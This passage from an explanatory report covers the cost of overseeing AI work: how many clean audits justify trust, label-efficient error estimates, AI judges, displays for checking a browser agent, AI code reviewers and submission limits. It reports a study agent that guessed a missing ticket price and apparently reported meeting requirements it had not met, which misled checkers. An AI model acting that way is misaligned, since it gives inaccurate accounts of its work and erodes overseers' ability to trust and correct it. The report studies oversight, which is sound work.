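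In the checking model described earlier, people could stop checking an AI's drafts once its error rate fell below 0.85%. Lijo calculates how many randomly chosen drafts a team must audit without finding an error before it can reasonably conclude that the rate is below its limit.

If a share q of drafts have errors, the chance that n random drafts are all clean is (1 − q)^n. The team wants enough audits that an AI at the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing. This gives a simple rule:

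clean audits needed ≈ 3 / tolerated error rate

For 0.85%, the exact number is 352. For 1% it is about 300, and for 0.1% about 3,000.

Suppose a thorough audit takes 15 minutes, while the team normally spends five minutes checking each draft. The 352 audits take 88 hours, about 59 more than normal checking would. If the AI passes and the team stops checking, the team makes up the extra time after another 704 drafts. The rule therefore suits high-volume work that changes little.

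An AI that meets the error limit can still fail the audit. If its true error rate is 0.42%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. Allowing one error requires about 560 audits and raises the chance of passing to only 31%. Auditors also have to be careful, because if they catch only half the errors, finding none in 352 drafts shows only that the true rate is below about 1.7%.

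A clean record in one kind of work is also weak evidence about another, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an AI agent's authority one class of action at a time. In Ahuja's study, one model was right 93% of the time overall but only 32% when reconciling balances. A team with ten kinds of work would need 3,520 clean audits and might have to repeat them after a model update. The team should also keep auditing a small sample afterwards, since tools can get worse without an update, as the algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals did.

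### Measuring error rates with fewer human labels

Audits add ongoing work, so it helps to know how few human judgements, or labels, they need. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, 80.5% of which it answered correctly. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and drew 200 to label.

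Sampling equal numbers of answers from each confidence group gave accuracy estimates that were typically off by 4.56 percentage points. Sampling in proportion to each group's share of the answers reduced that error to 2.46 points. An ordinary random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, which is better than equal sampling. Most answers were in the high-confidence groups, and equal sampling left too few labels for them. Concentrating on doubtful answers can help a reviewer catch errors, but it is a poor way to measure how common errors are.

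Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, consider how to divide labels between tasks. If their difficulty is known, the best number for each task is proportional to

√(importance × difficulty / cost per label)

Difficulty means how much human answers still vary after accounting for the AI's prediction. A task ten times as difficult as another, but equally important and costly, should get about 3.2 times as many labels. The difficulties are unknown at the start, so the method estimates them as the labels come in.

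In simulations, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an equal split to reach the same accuracy. In a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, it needed at most 4.5% fewer, even though the hardest question was about ten times as difficult as the easiest. On a project with 1,000 hours of labelling, that would save at most 45 hours. The method saves more when tasks also differ in importance and cost, but then someone has to decide how important each task is.

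#### When an AI judge saves labels

Another option is to have a second AI judge every answer and use human labels only to measure and correct the judge's mistakes. Choi and colleagues work out when this takes fewer labels than auditing the answers directly. Let a be the share of answers that are right, s the share of right answers the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. The judge saves labels if this ratio is above 1:

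labels for direct audit / labels with a judge = a(1 − a)(s − f)² / [a√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − a)√(f(1 − f))]²

Suppose 80% of answers are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge is correct 88% of the time, but the ratio is only 0.65, so people must label about 50% more answers than in a direct audit. If the judge accepts only 10% of the wrong answers, the ratio rises to 2.1 and people label about half as many answers as in a direct audit. The difference between the two acceptance rates, s and f, matters so much because when most answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly everything will still agree with people most of the time.

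Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a judge and the model it judged. Six pairings saved labels on the text questions, but none did on a second test that included images. The largest saving, 31%, came when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but using it would have required four times as many labels as a direct audit.

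Running the judge costs money too. It saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the six successful pairings. At $1 a label, the judge would save money in four of the six. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to test the judge on.

The comparison understates how useful AI judges can be, because it makes the estimate depend entirely on the judge. The method used by Ye and colleagues weights an AI's predictions by how well they match human answers, and can ignore them completely. With this method, a poor judge wastes the cost of running it but few human labels.

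### Making output easier to check

A clearer display could shorten each review of AI work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps alongside screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

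The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants recognised only 39% of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, and many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable. They recognised 65% when given a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but took about 525 seconds per task, compared with 390 for the other summaries. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough.

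For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the agent's steps and screenshots and compared this new display with the existing one.

| Measure | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Time to correctly accept a right answer | 208 seconds | 211 seconds |
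| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors 15% faster, though with so few participants this could be chance. They made 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The clearest change was that people who accepted a wrong answer felt more confident about it.

The new display also saved no time when the answer was correct. As agents improve, more of the answers people check will be correct, so a display that only helps people find errors faster will save less time.

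The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. Over-trust may therefore have cancelled out much of the benefit of making errors easier to find. FactReview, by contrast, checked papers' claims against outside evidence.

Participants also had to learn the new display, and several found it overwhelming. A working version would need software that writes accurate checklists, which the study did not test.

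### Making AI reviewers comment less

An AI reviewer can waste people's time with false alarms, so its designers may choose to have it miss some bugs in return for fewer wrong comments. OpenAI did this with its code reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers will stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. They express the value of a comment as

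chance it is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking any comment takes five, and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment is worth making if it has more than a 29% chance of being right. A style comment that would save only four minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right.

OpenAI's AI reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged changes needed bug fixes later, but gives no figures for this or for human review time. It warns that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

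Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for an AI reviewer to raise too many alarms when it only scores code to train another model, because nobody has to check each one.

#### What a quieter reviewer misses

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 AI reviewers on public GitHub projects. It counted a suggestion as useful if the developer acted on it, so precision was the share of suggestions that developers acted on. Coverage was the share of fixed issues that the tool had pointed out. Two of the researchers work for companies, including Greptile, whose tools were compared.

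Greptile had a precision of 73%, and its published scores imply a coverage of about 37%. CodeRabbit had the highest coverage, 50%, with an implied precision of about 55%. For every 100 issues that developers fixed, Greptile would have found about 37 and made about 14 suggestions that nobody used, while CodeRabbit would have found 50 and made about 41. Each additional issue CodeRabbit found therefore came with about two more unused suggestions. If each suggestion takes five minutes to dismiss, finding one more issue adds about ten minutes of review time, which many teams would accept for a serious bug.

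Teams don't always have to choose between precision and coverage. A third tool, Cubic, had the highest precision, at 75.5%, and its 47% coverage was close to CodeRabbit's. These figures could understate the precision of all three tools, since developers may ignore correct suggestions when they don't have time to act on them.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Code, running on two older models, found 23 to 29% of known issues, but only 7 or 8% of its comments were right. A developer would have had to read about 13 comments for each real issue. OpenCodeReview's system removes comments that the changed code contradicts, which raised the share of correct comments to 25 to 38%, but it found only 12 to 20% of the known issues.

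An AI review with no comments is least reassuring when the change is large. Zhang and colleagues found that AI reviewers missed far more problems in changes of 1,000 lines or more than in those of 50 lines or fewer. They also found that more than half of merged pull requests had no human activity after the AI's review. Some developers may have read the code without leaving a record, but others may have taken the lack of comments as approval.

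For some material, AI review can't replace human review. According to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), AI reviewers raised fewer than 4% of the concerns that people had raised about instruction files for coding agents. In one case, the AI reviewer praised the part of a file that referred to a folder that didn't exist.

Getting useful comments from AI code review also takes ongoing work. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers said AI comments were incomplete at least half the time. To improve the comments, 55% used instructions specific to their team or project, and 25% added lessons from human reviews.

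Even a very precise AI reviewer can give people more to read, as Anthropic's did.

### Making submitters bear more of the cost

Projects can reduce induced volume by limiting submissions or making them more expensive.

In 2026 GitHub let projects cap the number of pull requests that an outside contributor can have open at once. Pull requests that an AI agent opens for someone count towards that person's limit. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, developers were merging more than 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023.

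A cap on each contributor's open pull requests limits the backlog more than the number submitted over time. If 50 contributors can each have three open, maintainers never face more than 150 from them at once. But a contributor can open another as soon as the maintainers decide on one. If decisions take two days, one person could still submit 45 a month, and faster reviewing would allow more.

A maintainer of the AutoGPT project said the cap on pull requests had made the team want to review them again, but GitHub has not published any measured time savings. Maintainers have to keep a list of trusted contributors who may exceed the cap. The cap applies to each project separately, so it can't stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of projects.

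GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes stricter options, which let projects accept pull requests only from approved collaborators or turn them off entirely. These save the most reviewing time but also keep out useful contributions from strangers.

Reputation requirements have a similar drawback. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, received more than 30 vulnerability reports in about a month and began to require a minimum score based on a person's earlier reports on HackerOne. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that, since February, newcomers without a score have had to contact the security team through Slack. The team spends less time on bad reports but has to handle newcomers individually, and some people with a real finding may not bother to report it.

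HackerOne now requires people to verify their identity before submitting to programs that pay rewards. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* reports that the share of useful submissions is improving, but that the company had just had its busiest quarter on record. HackerOne had made several changes at once, so the separate effect of the identity checks is unknown.

A fee can discourage people from sending many submissions without shutting out newcomers. IJCAI-ECAI 2026, an AI research conference, charged $100 per paper under its *Primary Paper Initiative*, but waived the fee if none of the paper's authors appeared on another submission. The money was for reviewers. If a paper needs three reviews of four hours each, $100 comes to about $8 an hour, so the fee works mainly as a deterrent. The organisers have to check author lists and collect payments. They have not reported whether submissions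 fell.

Projects can also ask for evidence, which helps if reviewers can check it faster than the original claim. A maintainer can quickly run a test that fails without a patch and passes with it, but a long AI-written explanation just adds reading. Curl's automated tests help for the same reason.

These measures can move work from maintainers to contributors without reducing it. If a contributor spends 40 minutes preparing evidence that saves a maintainer 30, the total human time rises by ten minutes. Moving the work may still be worthwhile when one maintainer serves hundreds of contributors, but it won't help much when a project receives a very large number of good submissions, as curl did in 2026.
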